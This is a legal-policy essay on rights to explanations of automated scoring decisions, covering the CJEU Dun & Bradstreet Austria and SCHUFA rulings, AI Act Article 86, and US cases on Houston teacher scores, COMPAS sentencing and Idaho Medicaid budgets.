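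A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), in which D&B rated her as not creditworthy enough for the monthly payment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

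According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), D&B had given CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had equal weight in it. This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had refused her because it was supposedly too low. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had broken the law, because CK could not understand from the information how D&B had arrived at her score.

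D&B still gave her no further information. The ruling was final, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that D&B had already done enough to comply. CK challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court. The court thought it had to enforce the ruling but first needed to establish exactly what D&B had to disclose, so it appointed an expert.

The expert listed four things D&B should tell CK, and a fifth that would let her check them. An invented score illustrates how each is useful. Suppose a credit agency awards up to 100 points each for a customer's age, address and time at that address, and takes the average. One customer gets 70, 20 and 60 points, an average of 50, and the phone operator requires 55.

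| Item on the expert's list | In the invented score | What the customer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Her personal data | Date of birth, address, date she moved in | Whether the data are right |
| The formula | The average of the three values | Whether the three facts really have equal weight |
| Her value for each factor | 70, 20 and 60 | Which fact lowered her score, and whether the average is right |
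| The ranges of data that share a value | Every address in her district gets 20 | Whether she got the right value for her address |
| Scores from the six months before and after hers | Several thousand other results | Whether the agency used the same rule for everyone |

The agency could truthfully tell this customer that the three facts had equal weight, but she still wouldn't know that she had scored worst on her address.

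In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether customers have a right to information of this kind, even if it contains trade secrets or other people's data. The Court put the case on hold until it had decided a related one from Germany. It answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce.

### When a score counts as a decision

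Both cases concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 generally protects people from decisions that rest on automated processing alone and have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

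Article 15(1)(h) also gives people the right to find out from a company whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, the company must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what the processing means for them and what consequences it expects.

Credit agencies could avoid both articles by saying that they only calculated scores and left the decisions to banks. A bank could then say that an employee had made the decision. Of the two, only the agency knew the logic of the score. After a lender refused a loan to OQ, an applicant with a poor score, SCHUFA, the largest credit agency in Germany, argued that the lender had made the decision.

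The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. An agency that automatically calculates how likely someone is to pay makes an automated decision itself if another company "draws strongly" on the result when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The agency therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 and has to answer requests for information about its logic. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ruling did not determine how much the agency must disclose, a question the Court answered in CK's case.

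### What counts as meaningful information

The Court began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which varies between the EU's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information. The English "meaningful" and its German equivalent can suggest both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It did the same with "logic", which the Czech and Polish versions translate with words meaning "procedure" and "principles".

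The court then looked at the rest of the regulation. Article 12 requires companies to give people information in a concise and intelligible form. The main purpose of the information about the logic behind a decision is to let people use their rights under Article 22, and they cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

The Court concluded that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. It added several details:

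- A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough on its own. Nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used.
- A company cannot avoid the duty because its system is complex.
- For a credit profile like CK's, the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

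So the Court requires an explanation, and transparency alone is not enough. The invented lender that published all 500 of its decision trees would fail, while the one that published a four-line scorecard would probably pass. Much of the Vienna expert's list was designed for verification. Another expert could use the formula and the ranges to recalculate CK's score, but most customers would need someone to explain them. The Court did not forbid companies to disclose a formula, and for a score as simple as an average of three numbers, the formula may be the clearest explanation.

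The statement about different data resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. In the invented score, the customer needed 15 more points, so she would have got the contract with 35 points for her address, 85 for her age or 75 for her time at the address. The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she lived in another district, were in a better-scoring age group or had moved in at a different time. The Court did not specify which of these the agency has to mention, or whether one is enough. As with the loan applicant who had a thin credit file and high utilisation, a single true statement could mislead her about her options.

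The word "actually" also matters, because D&B may have described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. If the Vienna court finds that it did, D&B must give CK the profile it produced for the operator and explain why the result differed from the very good score it had reported to her. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, which could be a problem for a company that explained its refusals with LIME wherever LIME's simple model diverges from the real one.

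### Who gets to see a trade secret

The Vienna court worried that a right to information is useless if companies can give false information without anyone finding out. It asked whether CK must receive enough information to check D&B's account for herself.

The Court held that CK can obtain her own data and check that they are accurate, under the general right of access in Article 15. If D&B believes that the rest of the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether CK may see all of it or only part.

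This procedure takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule because the balancing must be done case by case. According to the regulation's preamble, trade secrets also should not lead a company to refuse all information. Selbst and Barocas expected ordinary legal tools to overcome both secrecy and lack of expertise. In CK's case, the Vienna court appointed an expert, and the Court of Justice required companies to submit the material they consider secret.

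But CK may have to trust a check that she cannot repeat. The Vienna court had asked what a person must still receive when part of the evidence goes only to a judge. It proposed a detailed minimum, including the inputs, their influence on the score and the reason for the rating. The Court of Justice answered with the general duty to balance and set no such minimum for confidential cases. The quality of the check will depend on whether the authority has the time and skill to test a scoring model. An authority that does can also look for problems affecting many customers, which CK could not find from her own file.

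### Whether the regulation contains a right to an explanation

Scholars had argued about this since before the GDPR began to apply in 2018. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 paper that the regulation guaranteed only a general explanation of how a system works, which a company can give in advance. In their view, it gave no right to an explanation of why the system reached a particular decision, which a company can give only afterwards.

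They had good textual reasons. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear in recital 71 but not in Article 22, and recitals are part of the preamble and not binding by themselves. Article 15 uses the same phrase about logic as Articles 13 and 14, which require companies to inform people around the time they collect the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. The phrase "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future.

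Andrew Selbst, who later wrote the article on intuition with Barocas, and Julia Powles replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, so it must enable that person to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were separate, because if a company explains its system in enough detail, people can combine the explanation with their own data and work out why they got their result.

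The Court's ruling supports Selbst and Powles. Like them, the Court reasoned from the purpose of the information, and it relied on recital 71 to interpret the binding text. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. This settles the main legal question against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, although they were right that the regulation as written left much room for doubt. They were also right about some of the limits on this right, which covers only decisions that count as solely automated and have serious effects, and does not normally entitle anyone to the full algorithm.

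In 2017, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought that even if the right existed, it was probably not the remedy people needed, since most individuals lack the time and expertise to use it. They preferred measures that regulate how companies build and run their systems, such as certification. The objection still stands after the ruling, and CK's experience supports it. She won before the authority and again before a court, and was still fighting over a small phone contract years later. Few people would have persisted that long, though other customers can now make their requests more easily by citing the judgment.

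The ruling also fits most of what Selbst and Barocas wrote about European law in 2018. They read the phrase about logic as requiring a logic-based explanation, and the Court's phrase "procedure and principles" clearly describes logic. But the Court would accept a statement of how different data would have changed one person's result, which may reveal only a small part of the rules.

### Contesting one result and showing discrimination

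If D&B gives CK everything the Court requires, she may discover that it used an old address, and have it corrected, or that it confused her with someone else. She can also ask for a human to review her case. But Article 22 sets no standard for the review, and the company may think it enough for an employee to look up the same points and confirm the refusal. If the data were right and the agency applied its rule correctly, CK has to challenge the rule itself.

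She can do this without understanding the model, by arguing that nothing about a phone contract made an automated score necessary. An automated decision is lawful only if one of the exceptions covers it, so if she is right, the refusal was unlawful even if the score predicts payment perfectly.

An explanation can also expose a rule that openly uses a protected characteristic, because the company must make clear which data it used. The Vienna expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that D&B might have processed. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in access to goods and services, so an explanation that listed sex as a factor would give CK an obvious starting point for a claim.

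A stand-in for ethnicity is much harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the phone contract, 200 of them from an ethnic minority, and the operator refuses everyone who lives in a district to which the agency gives a low score. If 120 of the minority applicants and 120 of the others live in those districts, the operator refuses 60% of the minority applicants and 15% of the rest. If minority applicants were spread evenly across the city, the same 240 refusals would amount to 24% of each group. In both cases, a refused customer would receive the same explanation, that she would have passed with a different address.

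EU law treats a neutral rule as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The explanation helps the customer somewhat, because it tells her that her address counted and she can now ask who lives in the low-scoring districts. She would need group figures to prove the disadvantage, but the right of access covers her own data, and under the CK ruling a list of other people's scores would go to the authority or the court.

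A company's silence can help a claimant. In 2012, the Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, a job applicant whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview, had no right to see information about the person who got the job. But it also held that a national court could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. This is a weaker version of the presumption that Grimmelmann and Westreich would apply to employers who cannot explain their models. Since the ruling in CK's case, however, companies have to explain, and a claimant cannot rely on silence when a company has fully explained a discriminatory rule.

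Companies can now produce the missing figures more easily. The GDPR gives its strictest protection to special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, health and religion, which makes it difficult to test a model's effects on the groups concerned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amends the AI Act to allow companies to process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendment applies to companies that develop AI systems and to those that use them, but only developers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias. It expressly creates no obligation for anyone else.

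Its safeguards also limit what a claimant could get from such a test. The company may not share the sensitive data with anyone and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data. A customer who suspects discrimination might learn from these records that a company tested its model, but would have to obtain the results some other way.

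### What happened after the rulings

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves national courts to decide the disputes. CK's case therefore went back to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to determine what D&B must tell her. That court can require more than a statement of how different data would have changed the result, because the Court of Justice said only that such a statement might be sufficient.

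The SCHUFA case likewise returned to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. According to the law firm Michalsons, that court had to decide whether a German exemption allows credit scoring based solely on an automated decision. The question has little to do with explanation, but it may matter a great deal, because an agency without a valid exception could not make its scoring lawful by explaining the scores better.

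Data protection authorities have started to punish companies that do not explain automated decisions. In September 2025, the Hamburg authority announced a fine of about 492,000 euros for a finance company whose system had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. The company did not respond adequately when they asked for the reasons. Such a fine gives companies a stronger incentive to explain than a single customer's lawsuit does, but it does not settle whether the rejections were justified.

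### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not cover many decisions in which a person plays a real part. If a bank employee considers an agency's score alongside an applicant's payslips and does not rely heavily on the score, neither the bank nor the agency has made a solely automated decision. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover cases like this.

Under the text published by the European Commission, the right applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be listed in Annex III of the act, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems used in areas such as employment and education. Annex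 III also lists systems for running critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them.

The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank might tell the applicant that the score was below its usual threshold and that the employee also considered their income and existing debts. The article does not mention the logic involved, so the explanation could be much closer to an American statement of reasons than to the account that D&B owes CK.

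The two rights also apply to different companies. After the SCHUFA ruling, a customer can ask the credit agency that calculated the score for an explanation. Article 86 applies to the organisation that used the system to make its decision. If that organisation is a bank that bought the score, it may be able to explain how much weight it gave the score but know little about what went into it.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the new right may have limited effect because it is secondary to the older one and covers only high-risk systems. This seems right for fully automated credit decisions. Article 86 could matter a good deal for decisions that a human makes with a machine's help, which may well be more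 common, especially if courts interpret "meaningful" as generously as they did in CK's case.

### The 2025 proposals to change both laws

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part about the AI Act is now law. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The new law postpones most of the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

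It is less clear when Article 86 applies. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps that as the general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

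The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027, and so nothing to explain. A customer could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed the article too if they had wanted to. The customer's argument fits the wording better, but a court might find it odd to enforce a right whose key term has no legal effect yet. The act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules for them begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. Some existing scoring systems may therefore remain exempt for longer.

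The proposed changes to the GDPR had not become law by late October 2026. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with Parliament were next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Commission had wanted to turn Article 22 into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Under its proposal, a company could have claimed that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision, which would have removed CK's best argument that the score was unlawful.

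The Council seems to have resisted this. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council draft had apparently dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a revised draft still described a right not to be subject to automated processing. Parliament and the Council could still agree on something else. The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. For someone collecting evidence of discrimination, that change could do more damage than a new version of Article 22.

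### California and Colorado

Two American states have adopted rules similar to Europe's. California's privacy regulator requires businesses, from January 2027, to notify people before using technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. People can opt out in some cases, and can ask how the system processed their information to produce its output and how the business used that output. This is close to what CK can demand, although businesses may withhold trade secrets without first showing them to a regulator, and the state's privacy law doesn't cover much of the data that banks hold. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, is modelled on the credit notice. People who received an adverse decision would learn the principal reasons and how far the AI system contributed to them, and could correct wrong data and appeal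 to a human where feasible. The act also required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a duty that does not depend on what a person can work out from an explanation. Colorado's legislature postponed the act in 2025 to leave time for amendments, so the duties that finally bind companies may differ.

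## Secret scores in American courts: teachers, sentencing and Medicaid

An American public body that relies on a score must also provide due process, which Selbst and Barocas left aside. Courts often use a test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. They weigh what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much of a burden it would put on the government.

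Schoolteachers in Houston, a convicted man in Wisconsin and adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho have all challenged scores whose workings they could not see. Houston used an elaborate statistical model of test results, Wisconsin used risk scales based mostly on criminal history, and Idaho added and subtracted dollar amounts. None of these was a complex learned model. A specialist with full access could probably have followed all of them, so the cases are mainly about secrecy and expertise rather than inscrutability.

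### Houston's value-added scores

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether a public school district could end teachers' contracts because of scores from a private company's secret software. From 2011 to 2015, the district rated teachers partly on their students' progress on standardised tests. Student progress counted for half of the overall rating from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in the following school year. Where it had enough test data, the district measured progress with EVAAS, a "value-added" model from the software company SAS.

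EVAAS compares the average progress of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. To allow for chance, the software divides the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

index = EVAAS score / standard error

An index of 2 or more was rated "well above" and one below −2 "well below", with three ratings in between. A teacher whose students fall 3 points short of the average has an index of −2.01 if the standard error is 1.49, and is rated "well below". If the standard error is 1.51, the index is −1.99 and the rating is "below". The teachers' expert, Jesse Rothstein, saw no meaningful difference between two such results.

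In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a target of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it classed as ineffective based on their EVAAS results. About a fifth of these teachers left in the 2011–12 school year, and a quarter in 2013–14.

SAS treated its equations, source code and decision rules as trade secrets and did not show them even to the district, which never audited the scores. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students whose results counted towards their score, but not all the test results behind it. The district conceded that teachers could not recalculate their scores from this information. Rothstein, who had far more access to the code, also failed to recalculate them.

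A teacher could not check one score on its own either, because EVAAS compares teachers with one another. The district told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, since laboratories have an accepted way to detect cocaine in urine, while researchers still argue about how to measure good teaching.

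The district objected that teachers could not use their due process rights to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. If a secret method is incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", so the government may have to stop using the formula.

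This reasoning concerns only whether SAS calculated the scores correctly, using the right data and its own rules. The teachers also argued that the scores were a bad measure of teaching because they were volatile and biased against teachers of certain classes, such as those with many English learners (a group also mentioned in Education Week, 2017). Smith dismissed this claim because the Constitution requires only that such a policy be a rational means to a legitimate goal, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effect on test results. Under this test, governments may use "blunt tools". Smith also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

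The teachers could therefore demand a way to check the calculation, but not a better method. Because the only surviving claim was about verification, the lawsuit would have posed much less risk to a district that used a crude formula but published it in full.

In May 2017 Smith allowed the claim about verification to go to trial, but the parties settled in October, before a final ruling. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not verify. According to the American Federation of Teachers, this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

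### Loomis and the COMPAS report

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a risk assessment from COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe. Writing for the state's supreme court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) explained that the assessment uses three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, to show the risk of offending before trial, of any new offence and of a violent one.

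The bars indicate how often a group of people with similar histories reoffends, much as an insurer estimates accidents among young drivers. According to the state's corrections department, someone who has never been violent can get a medium or high score for violence if they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have done badly under supervision.

Loomis scored high on all three bars. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the score's accuracy, that it described groups rather than him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

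Northpointe did not disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors or calculates its scores. As a result, the two sides could not agree on how it used sex. Loomis thought being male counted as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS only compared men with men and women with women. The court did not determine who was right. It held that considering sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on it.

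The court allowed the use of COMPAS for several reasons. The report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's record, such as 12 earlier arrests, and he could check them. He had the same copy as the judge, unlike the defendants in the older cases he cited, who never saw the material the judges relied on. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

The court also restricted how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS assessment must also carry these warnings:

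- Northpointe keeps the weights and the calculation secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
- Some studies suggest that COMPAS may classify too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

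The warnings are sensible, but a judge can do little with some of them. Knowing that the weights are secret does not help anyone decide whether to treat a score of eight as a six or ignore it. The defendant also gains little from the judge being equally uninformed. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

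Bradley concluded that the sentencing judge had given the score "little or no weight", largely because the judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without it. That may be true, but it is also a post hoc explanation, and nobody can rerun the sentencing to test it. Houston had also argued that its score was only one factor, but Smith rejected the argument because the district's own targets and renewal policy showed otherwise. The difference in outcomes therefore depended a good deal on evidence about how officials used the scores. Such evidence is part of transparency, even though it reveals nothing about the formula.

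### Whether checking one's own answers is enough

Suppose a COMPAS report lists 12 arrests when the right number is seven. If the formula counts every arrest, the correction might lower a score from eight to five, but if it treats every number above five alike, the score won't change. The second possibility is realistic, since one answer in Loomis's report was "5+". Because the formula is secret, a defendant who proves the mistake cannot tell the judge how much it affected the score.

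The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that New York's parole board had denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after he received a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the inputs, but without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs, he could not show how the mistake affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it. He later won parole by arguing that the board should release him despite the score.

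In 2020, Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct COMPAS from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found that the scores did not seem to depend on age in the way the developer's documents implied. They also found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores, which could have resulted from wrong inputs. They lacked the formula and some of the inputs, so they could not confirm this, and the developer disputed their account. With enough examples, outsiders can learn a good deal about how a secret score works, but not enough to settle whether one person's score is right.

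Outsiders have had more success judging how well COMPAS predicts, because that requires only scores and later arrests. Bradley cited three studies of its accuracy, including one from New York that found it satisfactory. A 2007 California review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard, an AUC of 0.70, but the violence scale did not.

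The news organisation ProPublica compared scores and outcomes for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The analysis required group figures, which Loomis's own report did not contain.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a simple formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data. This weakens the case for tolerating COMPAS's secrecy, although it does not reveal how COMPAS works. A state could publish such a formula, and any defendant's lawyer could check the result in a minute.

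Being able to check one's answers is therefore useful but not enough. This limit may not matter much if the judge gives the score no weight, but then there is little reason to show the judge the score.

### The Medicaid budgets in Idaho

In the Idaho case, unlike the other two, the plaintiffs obtained both the formula and the data behind it. They are adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for institutional care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, but live at home or in the community. The state sets a yearly limit on what each of them may spend on care. In 2011 it cut some of these limits by as much as 42% without explanation, according to the complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News Service.

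In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, Winmill explains how the state calculated a budget. An assessor visits, fills out a form of about six pages on the person's needs, and enters the answers into a computer. The software starts from a constant and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, the constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for age and added $8,881.87 for the living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

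The state at first called this formula a trade secret but had to reveal it early in the lawsuit, according to *ACLU Seeks Statewide Due Process Protections* by the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties organisation that represents the plaintiffs. Anyone with the formula can check the sum with a calculator, but this doesn't show whether $3,190.68 is the right amount to subtract for someone's age. To judge that, the plaintiffs' experts had to examine how the state had arrived at its numbers.

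Most of what they found appears in the same opinion, *Memorandum Decision & Order* (Winmill, 2016). The state started with 3,512 records of participants from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The state eventually loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 because the others lacked essential assessment data. Winmill put the unused share at 66%, but it was 79% of the original 3,512 records.

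The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. This could have been true if the missing records had been random, but the state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented. The state also pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. Winmill answered that this was no comfort to the 10% to 15% of participants whose budgets, by the state's own estimates, were too low. In a programme of about 3,600 people, that is roughly 360 to 540.

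The state knew that it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many budgets were too low. Before the state abolished a procedure for staff to reconsider the tool's figures, 62% of reconsidered budgets went up. People with inadequate budgets were probably more likely to ask for reconsideration, so this does not mean that 62% of all budgets were wrong, but it is still a poor result for a tool that staff no longer double-checked.

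Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, in violation of due process. The Houston teachers never obtained such a judgement on the method. Winmill's ruling is not easy to reconcile with Smith's, which allowed governments to use crude tools. One difference is that the Idaho plaintiffs could point to specific faults in the state's records and to tests the state had never run, while the Houston court had mostly rival opinions on whether value-added models work.

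The experts on each side disagreed about how to repair the tool, and Winmill did not try to settle the matter. The court ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. Three further plans had to ensure that participants:

- could see the parts of the assessment needed to challenge a cut, and use them at a hearing;
- had a competent person committed to helping them before the state confirmed a cut;
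- knew what "health and safety" meant, since they had to show a need under this heading to get a higher budget.

The parties had already agreed that participants and the public could inspect and copy the state's budget methods. Participants could also copy the data.

Due process required an explanation as well as access. In 2015 a federal appeals court had found the state's notices inadequate because they did not specify why budgets had gone down. The state's later draft let an assessor tick a box to say they had "verified" a change in someone's abilities. Winmill rejected it because a participant could not answer the claim without knowing what the assessor had relied on, such as a relative's comment or a medical report. This is an outcome-based explanation, like the credit notice, but the test is stricter because the explanation must be detailed enough for the person to prepare a defence.

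### What access achieved, and for whom

| | Houston | Wisconsin | Idaho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the inputs | Only in small part | Yes, for the answers listed in the report | Yes, once participants could use the assessment at a hearing |
| Reproducing the result | No, even for an expert with extra access | No | Yes, by adding up the amounts |
| Attacking the method | Yes, but the claim failed | Only with studies of scores and outcomes | Yes, using the state's data and testing records |

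Disclosure can protect people who cannot understand what they receive, though some people regard it as pointless in such cases. In Idaho, Penny Klossner, a service coordinator who helped participants with appeals, told the court that most of her clients could not read the notice and that none could manage an appeal alone. Disclosure still protected all of them, because their lawyers could hire a statistician to read the material. A single fault in the data behind the tool could affect thousands of budgets, so one expert's work could help everyone.

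This kind of help is expensive and slow. By March 2016 the plaintiffs' lawyers had earned $400,234 in fees, which the state had to pay, and they were still litigating. The case was worth this effort because it covered every participant in the programme. One person with an odd score would rarely find a lawyer willing to do as much, so individuals still need an explanation that they or a relative can use.

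The expert also needs enough information to check the score. In Houston, access to some of the code was not enough to reproduce a score, because the result depended on equations, rules and other people's test results that SAS withheld. Idaho's formula was also very simple, and a complex learned model is harder to read. Outsiders have attempted this with welfare-fraud models in the Netherlands.

### Trade secrets and gaming

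Companies that sell scoring systems to governments have a real interest in keeping their formulas secret. A competitor could copy a published formula, and a company that expected this might invest less or refuse government work. Courts can limit this risk by ordering a company to show its formula only to the other side's lawyers and experts, who may not pass it on. Wexler has argued that such orders protect trade secrets well enough in criminal cases, so companies should not be able to withhold the evidence altogether. In Europe, by contrast, disputed material goes first to an authority or a court, as in CK's case.

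Idaho's assessors rated abilities such as dressing and preparing meals in a booklet called the SIB-R, then copied the points by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The booklet's publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, objected that copying the booklet would reduce its sales and let people prepare their answers. Winmill found that the risk of error outweighed this harm, because nobody could prove a mistake in a booklet that the state kept out of the hearing. Participants needed only the relevant pages, and a court order could keep those confidential.

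The dispute returned when Idaho chose the SIS-A as a replacement. Its assessors interview people about 49 items and rate, from 0 to 4, the kind, frequency and daily amount of support they need. The state offered to give participants every rating and the scoring key, but not the manual, which sets out what assessors consider when choosing a rating. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2023), Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused to let the state withhold the manual throughout an appeal. Dale wrote that the assessment remained a "black box" without the manual, because participants could not show that an assessor had misapplied the standards.

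Dale did not require the state to give everyone the manual. The plaintiffs had asked for it only for people who acknowledged the copyright, and only after an assessment had led to a cut. Dale also suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual could help participants and testify for them. People who receive the manual after an assessment cannot use it to rehearse for the one they are appealing. They could still use what they learned at the next annual reassessment, but assessors also observe the person and discuss what they see, which makes it harder to invent needs.

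The risk of gaming depends on the input. A defendant who knows how heavily a score weighs past arrests still cannot change them. People can much more easily adjust their answers to an interviewer. Houston's teachers had an incentive to teach to the test because they were judged on test results, and keeping the equations secret did little to remove it.

The SIS-A's publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused to release the manual to participants under any circumstances and ended its arrangement with Idaho, so the state lost the tool. Yet the association's website offered the manual for sale. A policy described who was qualified to buy it, but the site did not explicitly stop anyone else from doing so, which makes the association's fear of disclosure hard to believe.

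In a further ruling in March 2025, Winmill held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline to replace the old system with a new tool (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025). He did not base the contempt finding on the manual, because he thought the state had chosen the SIS-A reasonably, after consulting a group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers, and that nobody had foreseen the dispute. He faulted the state for delaying the new tool on its own authority, while it received extra federal money during the pandemic, instead of asking the court for more time. The state had to pay a year of the plaintiffs' costs for monitoring the settlement.

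During the delay, participants could keep their budgets from before the disputed cuts if those were higher. But the state still had no fair new system in November 2025, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. A government could avoid much of this trouble by asking, before it signs a contract, whether the people it scores will be able to see the manual.

### Standards that judges develop

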